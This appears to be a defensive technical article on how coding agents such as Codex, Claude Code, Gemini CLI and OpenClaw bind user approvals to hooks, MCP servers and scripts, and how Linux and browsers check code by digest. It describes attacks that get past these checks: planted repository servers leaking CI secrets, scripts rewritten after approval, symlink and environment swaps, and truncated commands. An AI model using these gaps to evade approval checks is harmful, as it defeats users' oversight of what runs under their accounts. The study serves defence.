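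An organisation can use *managed hooks* to avoid the gap during review. Administrators supply these through system settings, device-management software, the cloud or a requirements file. Codex trusts them by policy, so the user does not have to review them and cannot turn them off from the hooks screen. Administrators can also make Codex ignore every other hook. Codex does not install or update the scripts that managed hooks run, so the organisation has to do that. The guarantee depends on who can write to the folder that holds those scripts.

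Google's *Gemini CLI hooks* describes a similar but narrower control. Gemini CLI computes a fingerprint from a project hook's name and command. If either changes, for example after a `git pull`, Gemini CLI treats the hook as new and untrusted and warns the user before running it. Mindgard's account of Gemini CLI concentrates on MCP servers and doesn't mention this check. Claude Code has no equivalent review for hooks, according to Datadog Security Labs.

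### What the digest leaves out

Datadog Security Labs found that Codex's hash covers a hook's definition but not the files it names. If someone edits one of those files, such as `load_notes.py`, Codex runs the new code under the trust granted before the edit.

This matters more for hooks that can answer permission requests in the user's place. Codex can run such a hook when it is about to ask the user for permission. If the hook allows the request and no other hook denies it, the user never sees the prompt. A project might use a hook script to approve harmless test commands, but a later edit could make the script approve everything without changing the digest of the hook's definition.

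Codex did not apply even that check to a project's MCP servers. When Datadog Security Labs tested this in August 2026, Codex started the servers once the user trusted the project, before the user's first prompt and without a review of the command. If the sales team defined `load_notes.py` as a hook and `sales_server.py` as a server, Codex would ask the user to review only the hook, although both definitions are instructions to run a Python script with the user's rights.

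Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) describes another change that month. The new version shows a trust prompt in an unfamiliar folder before loading any of the project's configuration. If the user declines, Codex skips the project's settings, hooks, rules, skills and MCP servers. This addresses CVE-2025-61260, an earlier flaw that let a repository redirect Codex to a settings folder inside the project and load MCP servers without a prompt. The prompt appears only once per folder, so it does little for people who have already trusted the project.

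Hashing the script as well as the definition would still miss code that the server downloads. An example in Microsoft's reference starts a browser-control server from npm and specifies the version as `@latest`, leaving the same gap as the version range in Cloudflare's example. Belt describes an attacker who publishes a malicious version of a package that an approved definition already names. To prevent this, the definition would have to name an exact version, and the agent would have to check the downloaded package against a recorded digest.

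A hook's digest also doesn't cover environment settings. A definition that begins with `python3` depends on `PATH` to find Python, so changing `PATH` can change which program runs. According to Anthropic (2026), since the release of 9 November 2026, Claude Code on Windows has skipped relative folders in `PATH` when looking for programs it starts itself, such as Git. Datadog Security Labs' demonstration used a relative folder inside the repository, but on a system with Unix-style paths, which Anthropic's release entry does not mention.

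### Runs with nobody to ask

Developers also run coding agents automatically, for instance to review each proposed change to a repository, with nobody there to answer an approval prompt. Under the Texas lecture's rule, the agent should fail closed and start nothing that needs approval.

Claude Code, by contrast, loads project servers without asking in non-interactive runs, in programs built with its development kit, and in most cloud sessions, according to Anthropic's documentation. Adversa AI tested this in its own GitHub repository. An automated job ran Claude Code on a branch containing a malicious server definition, and the server sent the testers the job's environment variables, including a fake secret they had planted. A stranger could do the same by proposing a change to a project that runs Claude Code on proposals before anyone has reviewed them.

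The person who sets up the job can prevent this with options Anthropic provides: blocking named servers, excluding the project's settings, or telling Claude Code to load only the servers listed on the command line. Adversa AI recommends running the agent only on branches that people have reviewed, and keeping production passwords and signing keys off the machine that runs it.

Codex is stricter with hooks, which need recorded trust even in an automated run. An operator can add `--dangerously-bypass-hook-trust` to the command to run all enabled hooks for that one run without comparing them with recorded approvals. OpenAI intends the flag for one-off automation whose hooks have already been vetted. Codex skips the comparison even if nobody has vetted the hooks, so a team that copies the flag into a permanent script loses the protection. It would be safer to check the repository against a list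 of approved digests before the job starts.

### Asking again when the content changes

Mindgard proposes a check similar to the one Codex uses for hooks, but covering more files. When the user trusts a project, the agent would compute SHA-256 digests of the configuration files that can start programs and of any scripts those files refer to. It would recompute the digests at the start of each session and, if one had changed, stop, show the old and new text and who committed the change, and ask for approval. If the user refused, the agent would not start the affected programs. Codex already computes a fingerprint of the project's configuration, so Mindgard thinks Codex only needs to cancel the old trust when the fingerprint changes.

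The number of prompts this causes depends on what each digest covers. Gemini CLI keeps its server definitions in a general settings file, so a digest of the whole file would require re-approval when someone changes an unrelated preference. Belt suggests a separate digest for each server, covering its command, arguments, environment variables, address and type. A change to one server would then leave the others approved. Belt's version leaves out the scripts, so it would need Mindgard's wider coverage to catch an edit to `sales_server.py`. OpenClaw covers part of this by binding an approval to the script's digest.

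Checking only at the start of a session also leaves a long gap between check and use. A hook may run before every tool call for hours, and the agent can edit the hook's script between runs. Claude Code's file tools prompt the user before changing its settings files, according to Anthropic, but an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can. To close this gap, the agent would have to check the script before each run, or run a private copy it made when the user approved the script.

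Stopping when a settings file changes is practical in at least one part of Claude Code, its remote-control feature. Since November 2026, a user who starts this feature can name a settings file for all the sessions it opens. Anthropic says that if the file changes, no new session starts until the user restarts the feature. Using the same approach for project servers would need a way for users to see the change and accept it.

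A repository's settings should not be able to approve its own MCP servers. Adversa AI recommends that Claude Code accept MCP server approvals only from outside the project, such as from the user's own settings, and ask about servers in a separate dialog that defaults to "no". Until Claude Code does this, an administrator or an individual developer can set a fixed list of permitted servers in its managed settings, which override anything in the repository. If the list identifies servers only by name, a server is still permitted after its command changes, so an empty list is safest for unfamiliar projects.

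Re-approval also doesn't protect against a bad server that the user accepts. VS Code can run local MCP servers in a sandbox on macOS and Linux, with rules for which files they may write and which internet hosts they may contact. The sandbox is optional, and it restricts reading only for files on a deny list, so someone has to add the folder with the SSH keys. For a server defined in the project, the sandbox setting is in the same file as the server's command, so a single commit can change the command and turn off the sandbox. Microsoft notes that VS Code automatically approves a sandboxed server's tool calls, which makes the sandbox rules more important.

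Datadog Security Labs advises treating the trust prompt for an unfamiliar repository as a request to run the project's setup script. It recommends opening such a project in a disposable environment that holds no sensitive credentials, even if a quick look through the files turns up nothing wrong. A malicious server could still damage the copy of the project in that environment, but there would be no SSH key there for it to steal.

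## OpenClaw: what an approved command has to be bound to

Codex's digest covers the command that starts a hook's script but not the script itself. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and can message through chat programs such as Slack and Telegram, tries to cover both when it asks the user to approve a command. Its developers reached this design by fixing one flaw after another. Six of the security advisories published between March and July 2026 describe ways OpenClaw could use something different from what someone had checked.

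OpenClaw has had many more advisories than those six. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026, of which 77 concerned the component that decides which commands may run. The analysis traces much of the trouble to the assumption that software can tell what a command is by examining its text. Severity labels call for some caution, though. By OpenClaw's own count, GitHub showed 109 reports marked critical, and the maintainers had closed 95 of them as invalid.

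### From request to execution

OpenClaw's *gateway* is the central program that connects the agent, the chat channels and the machines that run commands. A *node* is another machine paired with the gateway. Suppose the gateway runs on a small server, the sales project is on the user's laptop, and the laptop is a node. The agent asks to run `python3 report.py` there. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes what happens next, in roughly this order:

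1. OpenClaw compares the request with its policy, which can block every command, allow only listed ones, ask about the rest, or allow everything. The laptop keeps its own copy of the policy, and the stricter of the two applies.
2. If the policy requires approval, OpenClaw prepares a plan. It records the exact arguments, the *working directory* (the folder the command starts in), any environment variables set for the run, and usually the full path of the program. For a script, it also tries to record the state of the script file.
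3. The gateway stores the plan and sends a prompt to the user, who can allow the command once, allow it always, or deny it.
4. After approval, the gateway sends the stored plan to the laptop. If the agent has changed the command, the directory or the session in the meantime, the gateway rejects the run as a mismatch.
5. Just before the script starts, OpenClaw checks the file again and refuses to run it if it has changed.

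If no approval screen is reachable, OpenClaw refuses the command by default. A pending request expires after 30 minutes, twice the limit in the Texas lecture. The agent's tool returns an ID immediately, so the agent can carry on with other work while the request is pending. The check-to-use gap can therefore last up to 30 minutes, during which the agent may be editing the same project.

OpenClaw treats everyone who can log in to a gateway as a trusted operator, and it presents approvals as protection against accidents, not as a barrier between users. The danger comes from anyone or anything that can write files and request commands but cannot approve them, such as an agent misled by planted text.

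### The directory and the environment

`python3 report.py` runs whichever `report.py` is in the working directory. Up to version 2026.2.24, the gateway compared the directory as text, and the node worked out the real location later. If the directory was a symbolic link, someone could point the link at another directory after approval, and the text would still match. According to GCVE's *GHSA-MWCG-WFQ3-4GJC* (2026), the fix rejects a working directory that is a symbolic link, resolves the program's real path, and binds command-line requests to their exact arguments.

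That repair was incomplete because a link higher up the path had the same effect, as OSV's *CVE-2026-27545* (2026) records. For a command that starts in `/work/sales`, checking that `sales` is an ordinary folder doesn't help if `work` is a link. Version 2026.2.26 fixed this.

The same release stopped people from reusing an approval with different environment variables, which can change what a command does, as the altered `PATH` did in Claude Code. The new version requires a record that covers the arguments, the directory, the agent, the session and a hash of the environment. The developers also removed an older, looser kind of match, so a missing or mismatched record now blocks the run. OSV's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* (2026) adds that most default single-user setups do not rely on this approval path.

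Hashing the environment still left room for error. Until version 2026.4.2, the code that hashed the environment and the code that started the command treated some Windows-style variable names differently, so a variable could be left out of the hash and still reach the program, according to OSV's *GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47* (2026). The developers made both handle names in the same way. NixOS, a Linux distribution that tracks security flaws in its packages, lists another problem in versions before 2026.6.5, caused by differences between the gateway's environment and the node's.

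### The script, and the programs that run scripts

In OpenClaw through version 2026.3.7, an approval for `sh ./script.sh` covered the command text but not the script's contents. Someone could change the script after the approval, and OpenClaw would run the modified script because the command's arguments had not changed (CVE-2026-32921).

The first fix, on 7 March, recorded snapshots of shell scripts and of scripts run by a few interpreters. A day later, a maintainer reviewing the change found that it missed Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript. A second fix on 9 March added them, according to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026). From then on, OpenClaw compared the script with its snapshot before running it and refused if they differed.

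The list still did not include `tsx` or `jiti`, which run TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. When a command began with a program that was not on the list, OpenClaw took no snapshot and therefore skipped the final comparison. OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026) describes this flaw, CVE-2026-32978.

Since version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw refuses any interpreter command that needs approval unless it can tie the command to exactly one local file. Just adding two more names could have left other gaps to be reported later. The release also lets OpenClaw identify the file for more runners, so the rule blocks less ordinary work. OSV's *CVE-2026-32979* (2026) describes a companion flaw, fixed in the same release, in which commands ran even though OpenClaw could not bind an exact file.

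This was the most important change in the series. Every gap in the developers' knowledge let unchecked code run under the fixed list, but under the refusal rule many of those gaps lead to a blocked command, which a user will notice and report.

OpenClaw still has to recognise which commands are interpreter commands, because refusing every command that takes a file name would block many ordinary programs. An April advisory for CVE-2026-41360 suggests how this can go wrong. The JavaScript package manager pnpm can start a program through `pnpm exec` or `pnpm dlx`. OpenClaw looked for a local script inside the first form but not the second, so someone could replace a script approved through `pnpm dlx` without invalidating the approval. Corgea's *OpenClaw* places the bug in the code that plans commands. The bug was still present in version 2026.4.1, after the refusal rule had come in, and version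 2026.4.2 fixed it by binding the local script in both forms.

### A file checked by its path and then reopened

OpenClaw also inspects some scripts before they run. The inspection checked that the script's path was inside the agent's workspace, then opened the file by the same path. A process on the machine could swap the file between those two steps, so OpenClaw might inspect a file outside the workspace. GitLab's *GHSA-gj9q-8w99-mp8j* (2026) and OSV's *CVE-2026-43529* (2026) both describe this race condition.

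This is the mildest of the six because it affects which file OpenClaw reads during the inspection, not which file it runs. GitLab scored its only impact as a small loss of confidentiality. Version 2026.4.10 fixed it. The general remedy for this kind of race is to open the file once and use that open file for both the check and the read.

OpenClaw's check just before running a script may leave a similar gap. The advisories describe a comparison with the earlier snapshot but do not mention running a private copy, which would close the gap.

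### Showing the whole command

Binding an approval to the right command does little good if the user saw a different one. Before version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw's prompt could show only an inner command, such as `jq --version`, which prints the version number of a harmless utility. The prompt left out the program that OpenClaw would use to run that command, and that program could do something else. The fix in OSV's *GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp* (2026) binds the approval to the exact arguments that OpenClaw will execute and keeps the inner command only as a secondary preview.

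In a related problem, OpenClaw shortened very long commands on the approval screen but stored the full text for execution, so a user could approve a harmless beginning without seeing what came after it. Checking the stored command for changes before running it would not have caught this, because it had not changed. The flaw appeared in OSV's *CVE-2026-53829* (2026) on 12 June and in GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026) on 2 July. Version 2026.5.18 was the first stable release with a fix. Corgea's *OpenClaw* recommends that anyone who cannot yet upgrade avoid approving unusually long commands and let only trusted operators approve.

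Showing every character solves the technical problem, but few people will read five thousand characters on a phone. OpenClaw would probably protect users better by refusing to seek approval for commands above some length and telling the agent to put the code in a file.

Kumar (2026), in *Loopjacking*, found that displaying the complete operation and comparing it exactly with what was about to run blocked the attacks tested.

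Even a complete command, such as `python3 report.py`, may tell the user little about the code it runs. OpenClaw's documentation describes prompts that contain the command, but it doesn't mention showing the script's text. The snapshot also records the file as it is when OpenClaw prepares the plan. If the user reads `report.py` in the morning, and the agent edits it at noon and then asks to run it, the snapshot will contain the noon version, but the prompt will look the same as it would have for the morning version. A prompt could make the edit visible by showing what has changed since the last approved run.

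### How serious the flaws were

Security databases rate flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. Two versions are in use:

| Advisory | What OpenClaw failed to bind or show | Affected versions | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| CVE-2026-32043 | Real location of the working directory | Before 2026.2.25 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| CVE-2026-32921 | Contents of the script | Before 2026.3.8 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
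| CVE-2026-32978 | Scripts started by unlisted runners | Before 2026.3.11 | – | 9.4 |
| CVE-2026-41360 | Local scripts started by `pnpm dlx` | Before 2026.4.2 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| CVE-2026-43529 | The file that passed the location check | Before 2026.4.10 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| CVE-2026-53829 | The end of a long command | Before 2026.5.18 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

The severity scores are a poor guide for comparing the flaws. CVE-2026-32921 and CVE-2026-32978 both let someone rewrite a script after approval and have it run, yet OSV's *CVE-2026-32921* (2026) gives the first 5.3 and OSV's *CVE-2026-32978* (2026) gives the second 9.4. The lower score is based on limited damage and the higher one on severe damage that spreads to other systems, although a rewritten shell script could do as much harm as a rewritten TypeScript one.

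The assessors also disagree about how severe the symbolic link flaw is. GitLab's *GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc* (2026) scores it 7.5, based on an attacker on the network with no account, while VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.25* scores it 5.9, based on local access, an account and favourable conditions. VulnCheck's assumptions fit better, because somebody has to change a link on the node's disk. GitLab's *GHSA-w6wx-jq6j-6mcj* (2026) scores the pnpm flaw 5.3, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-41360* (2026) scores it 6.7 under the same generation of the scoring system.

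### The current rule

For interpreter commands, OpenClaw currently always binds approval to the exact arguments, the working directory and the environment. It also tries to bind approval to one script file, looking inside common package-manager commands such as `npm exec` and `npx` to find it. If it cannot identify exactly one local file, it refuses to run the command.

OpenClaw's documentation describes the file binding as "best-effort" rather than a complete model of how interpreters load code. Approval therefore does not guarantee that a script has been fully checked.

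The refusal affects two common kinds of command. A *package script* is a named command in a JavaScript project's settings file. For example, `npm run report` might start three programs in turn without naming any of them. *Inline code* is a program written directly on the command line, as in `python3 -c "print(2+2)"`, so there is no script file to bind. For such commands, OpenClaw recommends a sandbox, a separate machine, or an explicit decision to trust the command and accept whatever it may load.

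The last option removes the check. A user tired of refusals could add `npm` to the list of allowed programs, and every package script would then run without a prompt unless the user also restricts its arguments. A sandbox or a separate machine takes more work to set up, but it limits what even unreviewed code can reach.

The full text of inline code is in the command's arguments, which OpenClaw binds exactly, so the approval covers more of the program than it does for a script that imports modules. The documentation is not entirely clear about how OpenClaw handles inline code. The rule above lists it among the commands that OpenClaw refuses, but the `strictInlineEval` setting makes it require explicit approval even when the user has already allowed the interpreter. With that setting on, choosing "allow always" does not create a lasting permission for inline code. The refusal may apply only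 to some ways of running a command.

For other commands, "allow always" can weaken the binding considerably. It adds an entry to the allowlist, which identifies a program by its name or path and can also restrict its arguments. An operator could write an entry like this for the sales report:

```
"pattern": "python3",
"argPattern": "^report\\.py$"
```

This permits `python3 report.py` and excludes `python3 other.py`, unless a broader entry for `python3` permits the second. None of the documented fields holds a digest of the script. If the agent rewrites `report.py`, the entry will still match, so a policy that allows listed commands without a prompt will also allow the new version. Cursor had the same weakness when it identified approved servers by name. A user who wants the script's contents checked has to approve each run separately or set OpenClaw to ask every time.

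OpenClaw also lets a short list of programs run without individual approval because they only transform text passed to them. The defaults are `cut`, `uniq`, `head`, `tail`, `tr` and `wc`. OpenClaw rejects file names in their arguments and runs them only from trusted system folders. This resembles Miller's example of `cat`, except that each program still runs with the account's full rights. OpenClaw warns against adding Python, Node.js or a shell to the list, because they can run code.

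The security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw in 2026 and confirmed 24 flaws, two of them rated high, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarizes the project's own account. The recurring problems still included differences between what OpenClaw had checked and what it later acted on. The developers have since fixed the flaws that needed action.

### A bound script that imports an unbound module

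Suppose the sales project is in `/work`, and `report.py` imports `totals.py` as before. At 14:00, the agent asks to run the report. OpenClaw prepares this plan (labels simplified):

```
arguments    python3 report.py
directory    /work
environment  hash of the variables set
program      /usr/bin/python3
script       report.py as of 14:00
```

The user is in a meeting and doesn't see the prompt until 14:20. At 14:10, while working on another request, the agent notices some negative amounts in the sales data. They are refunds, but the agent takes them for typing errors and changes `totals.py` to skip them.

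When the user approves the run, OpenClaw compares all five entries and finds no difference. Python then runs the approved `report.py`, and the line `import totals` loads the edited module. The summary now includes all of March's sales but leaves out the refunds.

Other changes during those 20 minutes would have had different results:

| Change between 14:00 and 14:20 | What OpenClaw does |
|---|---|
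| The agent edits `report.py` | Refuses the run |
| The agent changes the requested folder | Rejects the run as a mismatch |
| The agent edits `totals.py` | Runs the edited module |
| Someone updates a package that `totals.py` imports | Runs the new package |

The refusal rule does not catch the edited module because the rule applies only to the file named in the command, not to files that the script opens later. `python3 report.py` names exactly one file, so it passes. OpenClaw could refuse every script that imports something, but that would block nearly all useful Python programs.

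The agent could combine `report.py` and `totals.py` into a single file before asking for approval, so that the snapshot covers both. This works well for small projects, though Python's standard library and any installed packages would remain outside the snapshot. The operator could also stop the agent from writing to the project while an approval is pending, but this would hold up the agent's other work. To catch the change to `totals.py` directly, the interpreter or the operating system's kernel would have to check the module when Python loads it.

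## Linux and web browsers: checking a digest where code is loaded

Linux and web browsers can both check code as it loads. Whoever runs the machine or the website decides in advance which code to permit, usually by listing digests or trusted signatures. The kernel or the browser then blocks any code that doesn't match, without asking the user.

### fs-verity: a file that cannot change

fs-verity, a feature of the Linux file systems ext4, f2fs and btrfs, hashes a file and then stops its contents from changing. When a program turns it on for a file, the file system splits the contents into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It packs those hashes into new blocks, hashes these too, and continues until only one block is left. The hash of that block is the *root hash*, and the whole structure is a *Merkle tree*.

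`totals.py` probably fits into one block, so its root hash is the hash of that block. A one-megabyte program (1,048,576 bytes) has 256 blocks. Their SHA-256 hashes fill two more blocks, and the hashes of those two blocks fit into one more. To check any block of the program, the kernel computes at most three hashes, one for each level of the tree, and doesn't have to read the whole file.

The root hash alone could be ambiguous, because a small file might contain the same bytes as the top block of a large file's tree. The file's digest is therefore a hash of a short record that includes the root hash and the file's size.

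According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fsverity.rst*, once fs-verity is on for a file, nobody can open that file for writing, even with write permission. The kernel checks each block as it reads it from disk, and the read fails if the block doesn't match. A program also can't turn fs-verity on while another program has the file open for writing. This prevents anyone from rewriting the file in place between the check and the run.

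The agent could still delete `totals.py` and put a different file in its place, so something has to read the current file's digest and compare it with a trusted one.

### Integrity Policy Enforcement

Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), a security module in the Linux kernel, makes this comparison for programs. An administrator could write a policy like this (digest shortened):

```
policy_name=Sales policy_version=0.0.1
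DEFAULT action=DENY
op=EXECUTE fsverity_digest=sha256:fd88... action=ALLOW
```

The last line allows one file to run, and the line above it blocks everything else. IPE checks a program when it starts and each compiled library when the program loads it, so a changed library fails the check even if the main program is the same. This policy would therefore block the program's own libraries. A practical policy would also allow files with a trusted signature, or everything on a signed, read-only disk image.

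IPE accepts a new policy only if it is signed with a certificate the kernel trusts. An update must also have a higher version number, which stops an attacker from restoring an old policy that allowed a vulnerable program. If the policy lists programs by digest, each new release of a program needs a new signed policy.

That is manageable on a firewall or another device with one fixed job. The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* recommends it for such devices and describes its use on general-purpose computers as "a long-way off", partly because most Linux packages are signed but the files inside them aren't.

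### Why a script gets past the rule

When the agent runs `python3 report.py`, the kernel starts Python, and IPE checks Python's digest and allows it to run. Python then opens `report.py`, which the kernel handles the same way as opening `march.csv`. The kernel never executes `report.py` or `totals.py`, so IPE checks neither.

If the agent starts the script directly with `./report.py`, the kernel treats it as an executable file and IPE can refuse to run it. The two commands can therefore have different results for the same script. The kernel developers' *Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)* (2024) aimed to make the results the same.

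### AT_EXECVE_CHECK: asking the kernel about a script

Linux 6.14, released in 2025, added a flag called `AT_EXECVE_CHECK` to `execveat`, a system call that starts programs. With the flag, the kernel runs its security checks on a file and returns the result without starting anything. Python could open `report.py`, check the open file this way, and run the script only if the kernel would allow it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) tells interpreters to check every file that contains code, and to check the open file rather than its path so that nobody can swap the file between the check and the run. If Python followed this advice, it would also check `totals.py` when importing it.

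Without Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE) or a similar mechanism, the kernel's check on whether a script may execute depends mainly on the file's execute permission, which an agent can usually give its own script. With IPE, the result can depend on the script's digest.

Two settings on each process tell an interpreter whether to obey the answer. `SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE` covers script files, and `SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE` covers code that someone types or puts on the command line. For a `report.py` that the policy doesn't permit, the combinations should work like this:

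| Restrict files | Deny interactive | `python3 report.py` | `python3 -c "print(2+2)"` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Runs | Runs |
| On | Off | Refused | Runs |
| Off | On | Runs | Refused |
| On | On | Refused | Refused |

Even with both settings off, the interpreter should request the check but ignore the result, so that administrators can see in their logs what a stricter setting would block. A container runtime or sandbox can turn the settings on and lock them, so an agent's harness could do the same for the commands it starts.

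This approach needs less care with environment variables than OpenClaw's. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it is acceptable for a caller to change `PATH` so that a different program runs, because the policy must also permit that program.

A script can still change after the kernel checks it and before the interpreter reads it. The kernel normally blocks writing to a program while it runs, but not to a script that an interpreter has opened. Salaün (2025), in *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, proposed a way for interpreters to block writing too. Christian Brauner, who maintains that part of the kernel, refused it, arguing that applications should solve the problem themselves and that making arbitrary files unwritable would break other software. Another developer, Aleksa Sarai, pointed out that anyone who needs this protection would probably use fs-verity, which makes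 the file read-only anyway. If an IPE rule requires an fs-verity digest, the script's contents can't change between the check and the read, as long as the interpreter uses the same open file for both.

### Which interpreters make the check

No mainstream interpreter appears to support the check in its standard release yet. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference in September 2024 listed Python, Perl and Bash among the programs that needed changes. Almost a year later, a talk at Linux Security Summit Europe (2025) still described adapting interpreters as a next step. Python has a proof of concept. For Node.js, l0kod's *Script execution control on Linux* lists the changes the project would have to make, and the request was still open in May 2025. The C library musl had no convenient function for calling `execveat` in June 2026, when *add execveat syscall wrapper* (Soss, 2026) proposed one.

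Compatibility is one reason for the delay. During an earlier version of the project, Python developer Christian Heimes (2020) wrote that Python could not change its default behaviour, and he planned a separate, restricted Python program instead. The two process settings should make compatibility easier to maintain, since Python would behave as before until someone turned them on.

Support in one interpreter isn't enough if the machine has others that skip the check. In *Add a new AT_CHECK flag to execveat(2)*, the Python developer Dower (2024) noted that using a Python that skips the check is a trivial way around it. IPE can help because interpreters are compiled programs, so a policy can allow only those that make the check. But Dower accepted that code that passes the check may then bypass later checks, and left it to the code's auditors to catch this. For example, if an approved `report.py`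 downloads text and passes it to Python's `exec` function, the kernel has no file to check.

### Content Security Policy: hashes in a web page

Browsers have a similar problem with scripts in web pages. If a website shows visitors' comments without filtering them properly, an attacker can post a comment that contains a script, and other visitors' browsers will run it with all the access the page has. A *Content Security Policy* is a set of rules that a website sends along with a page, and the browser enforces them. One kind of rule lists the hashes of the scripts that may appear directly in the page, known as inline scripts. MDN's *CSP* gives this example (hash shortened):

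```
Content-Security-Policy:
  script-src 'sha256-B2yPHKaX...'

<script>
const inline = 1;
</script>
```

The browser hashes the text between the `script` tags, finds the result in the policy and runs the script. If someone changes `1` to `2` or adds a space, the hash no longer matches and the browser blocks the script. The attacker's comment fails too, because its hash isn't in the policy. The browser already holds the text it is about to run, so nobody can swap a file between the check and the run.

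For scripts in separate files, the page can include the expected hash in an `integrity` attribute. The browser compares the downloaded file with that hash, and the policy can require the same hash. A policy of this kind also blocks `eval`, JavaScript's function for running text as code, unless the website allows it. This prevents an approved script from using `eval` to run unapproved code, as a Python script can with `exec`.

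### What strict-dynamic gives up

Many scripts load other scripts, and listing them all is tedious. A website can add `'strict-dynamic'` to its policy, which extends trust from an approved script to the scripts it loads. Suppose a sales page has an inline script whose hash is in the policy, and the script contains these lines:

```
const s = document.createElement("script");
s.src = "https://charts.example/draw.js";
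document.head.appendChild(s);
```

The browser checks the inline script and then runs `draw.js` without comparing it with any hash. If the owner of `charts.example` changes `draw.js`, the new code will run under the old approval, much as a skill can fetch changed content while the skill itself stays the same. Unlike in OpenClaw's case, where `totals.py` also goes unchecked, the website openly chose to allow this.

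W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026) warns of a worse case, in which the policy allows any script because an attacker can influence the address that the approved script loads from. The browser still blocks scripts that an attacker inserts directly into the page's HTML, the main attack these policies are meant to stop. W3C includes `strict-dynamic` in its recommended policy because it makes deployment easier, but says developers should avoid it when possible.

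The website can keep the convenience and still cover `draw.js` if the inline script also sets `s.integrity` to the expected hash. The inline script then contains the digest of `draw.js`, so the one hash in the policy covers both, just as a root hash covers every block below it. But every new release of `draw.js` would then require a new inline script and a new policy.

Ibarra Lopez and Acer (2025), in *Extending supported hashes in script-src*, say that checking a script's digest is often impractical for scripts that change frequently, such as those that collect visitor statistics. They describe a Chrome trial of two new kinds of hash. One allows a particular piece of text to be passed to `eval`. The other is a hash of a script's address, and it permits whatever that address serves. Although the address hash looks like a digest of code, it works like Cursor's old approval of MCP servers by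 name. It is still stricter than trusting a whole host, which was the usual alternative for such scripts.

### Using these checks for code an agent writes

Both systems suit code that someone publishes and then leaves unchanged for a while. An agent may rewrite `report.py` ten times in ten minutes, and no publisher signs any version. If the harness signed whatever the agent wrote, the kernel's check would only confirm that the script had come through the harness.

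The Linux mechanisms could still enforce an approval after a person gives it. Suppose the agent works in a virtual machine whose interpreter and libraries are on a signed, read-only disk image. When the user approves `report.py` and `totals.py`, a program the agent can't control copies both files, turns on fs-verity and attaches a signature. One IPE rule allows all files signed this way, so a new script doesn't need a new policy. If the agent then replaces `totals.py`, the new file has no signature, and a Python interpreter that makes the check refuses to import it. OpenClaw's binding covers only one script file, so it allows that change.

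The signature covers a file's contents but not its name or purpose. fs-verity lets programs rename a protected file, so the agent could rename an approved `cleanup.py` to `totals.py`, or put back an old approved version with a known bug. Python would import either one. W3C describes the same problem in browsers. If a website approves a one-line script that transfers money when the user clicks a button, an attacker may be able to insert the same line so that it runs without a click. On Linux, the harness could prevent the renaming by keeping approved files in a folder the agent can't write to.

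It is unclear whether any agent harness uses fs-verity, IPE or `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`. OpenClaw and Codex compare digests or snapshots in their own code, which works on other operating systems too.

For now, the Linux checks would be most useful for compiled programs that rarely change, such as an MCP server built as a native program. IPE can check these today without interpreter support. The sales team's `sales_server.py` would need a version of Python that makes the check, and the agent's half-finished drafts of `report.py` would still need a sandbox.

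## Agent skills: fixed files that fetch changing content

A kernel or browser can check a script against a list of digests, but agents also act on ordinary prose. A skill is mostly prose, and it can send the agent to a web page that someone rewrites after the user approves the skill.

### What a skill contains

Suppose the sales team turns its monthly routine into a skill:

```
monthly-report/
  SKILL.md
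  assets/logo.png
  reference/layout.md
  scripts/report.py
```

`SKILL.md` opens with a short description, such as "Summarises a month of sales", followed by instructions. Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, list five parts of a skill, which an agent loads at different times. The descriptions of all installed skills are always in the model's context, the text it works from. When a request matches a description, the agent loads that skill's instructions. It opens reference documents only when it needs them, and runs the scripts as ordinary programs. Assets, such as the logo, are files that the instructions or scripts use. Google Cloud (2026) explains that loading material only as needed keeps the context from filling up.

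The instructions can matter as much as the scripts. If `SKILL.md` tells the agent to subtract refunds and someone removes that step, the March summary will be as wrong as it was after the agent edited `totals.py`, even though no script has changed. Instructions can also lead the agent to write or download a new program, so a skill without any code can still cause code to run under the user's account. According to The Hacker News (2026), an agent gives a skill roughly the same authority as a request from the user. A compiler such as TACIT's can reject a script that uses the wrong capability, but it can't check English instructions in the same way.

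### One digest for a whole folder

An approval should therefore cover every file in the skill. A program can do this by hashing each file, listing the results in a fixed order, and hashing the list. Suppose the skill also uses the shared module `totals.py` through a symbolic link:

```
file  SKILL.md             9f2c...
file  assets/logo.png      b81a...
file  reference/layout.md  41d0...
file  scripts/report.py    c07e...
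link  scripts/totals.py    ../../shared/totals.py
```

The SHA-256 hash of this list is the folder's digest. Changing any file changes its line in the list, and therefore the digest.

The list has to include file names, because a digest of the contents alone could miss a change of names. If the folder also held `layout-old.md`, someone could swap the names of the two layout files without changing their contents, and the agent would follow the old layout.

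The program can either follow the link and hash the module, or record only where the link points. Recording the target reveals when someone replaces a file with a link, and keeps the program from reading files outside the skill. But then an edit to `shared/totals.py` doesn't change the digest, which is the same gap OpenClaw has with imported modules. It is probably safest to reject any skill with a link that leads out of its folder.

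Python saves compiled copies of modules, so a skill's digest may change just because the skill has run. Leaving those copies out of the digest would stop the false alarms, but it would also let an attacker hide malicious code in them. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes a test skill with harmless source code and a malicious compiled copy. A harness could delete compiled files when it installs a skill and store any new ones outside the skill's directory.

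### The AIR test

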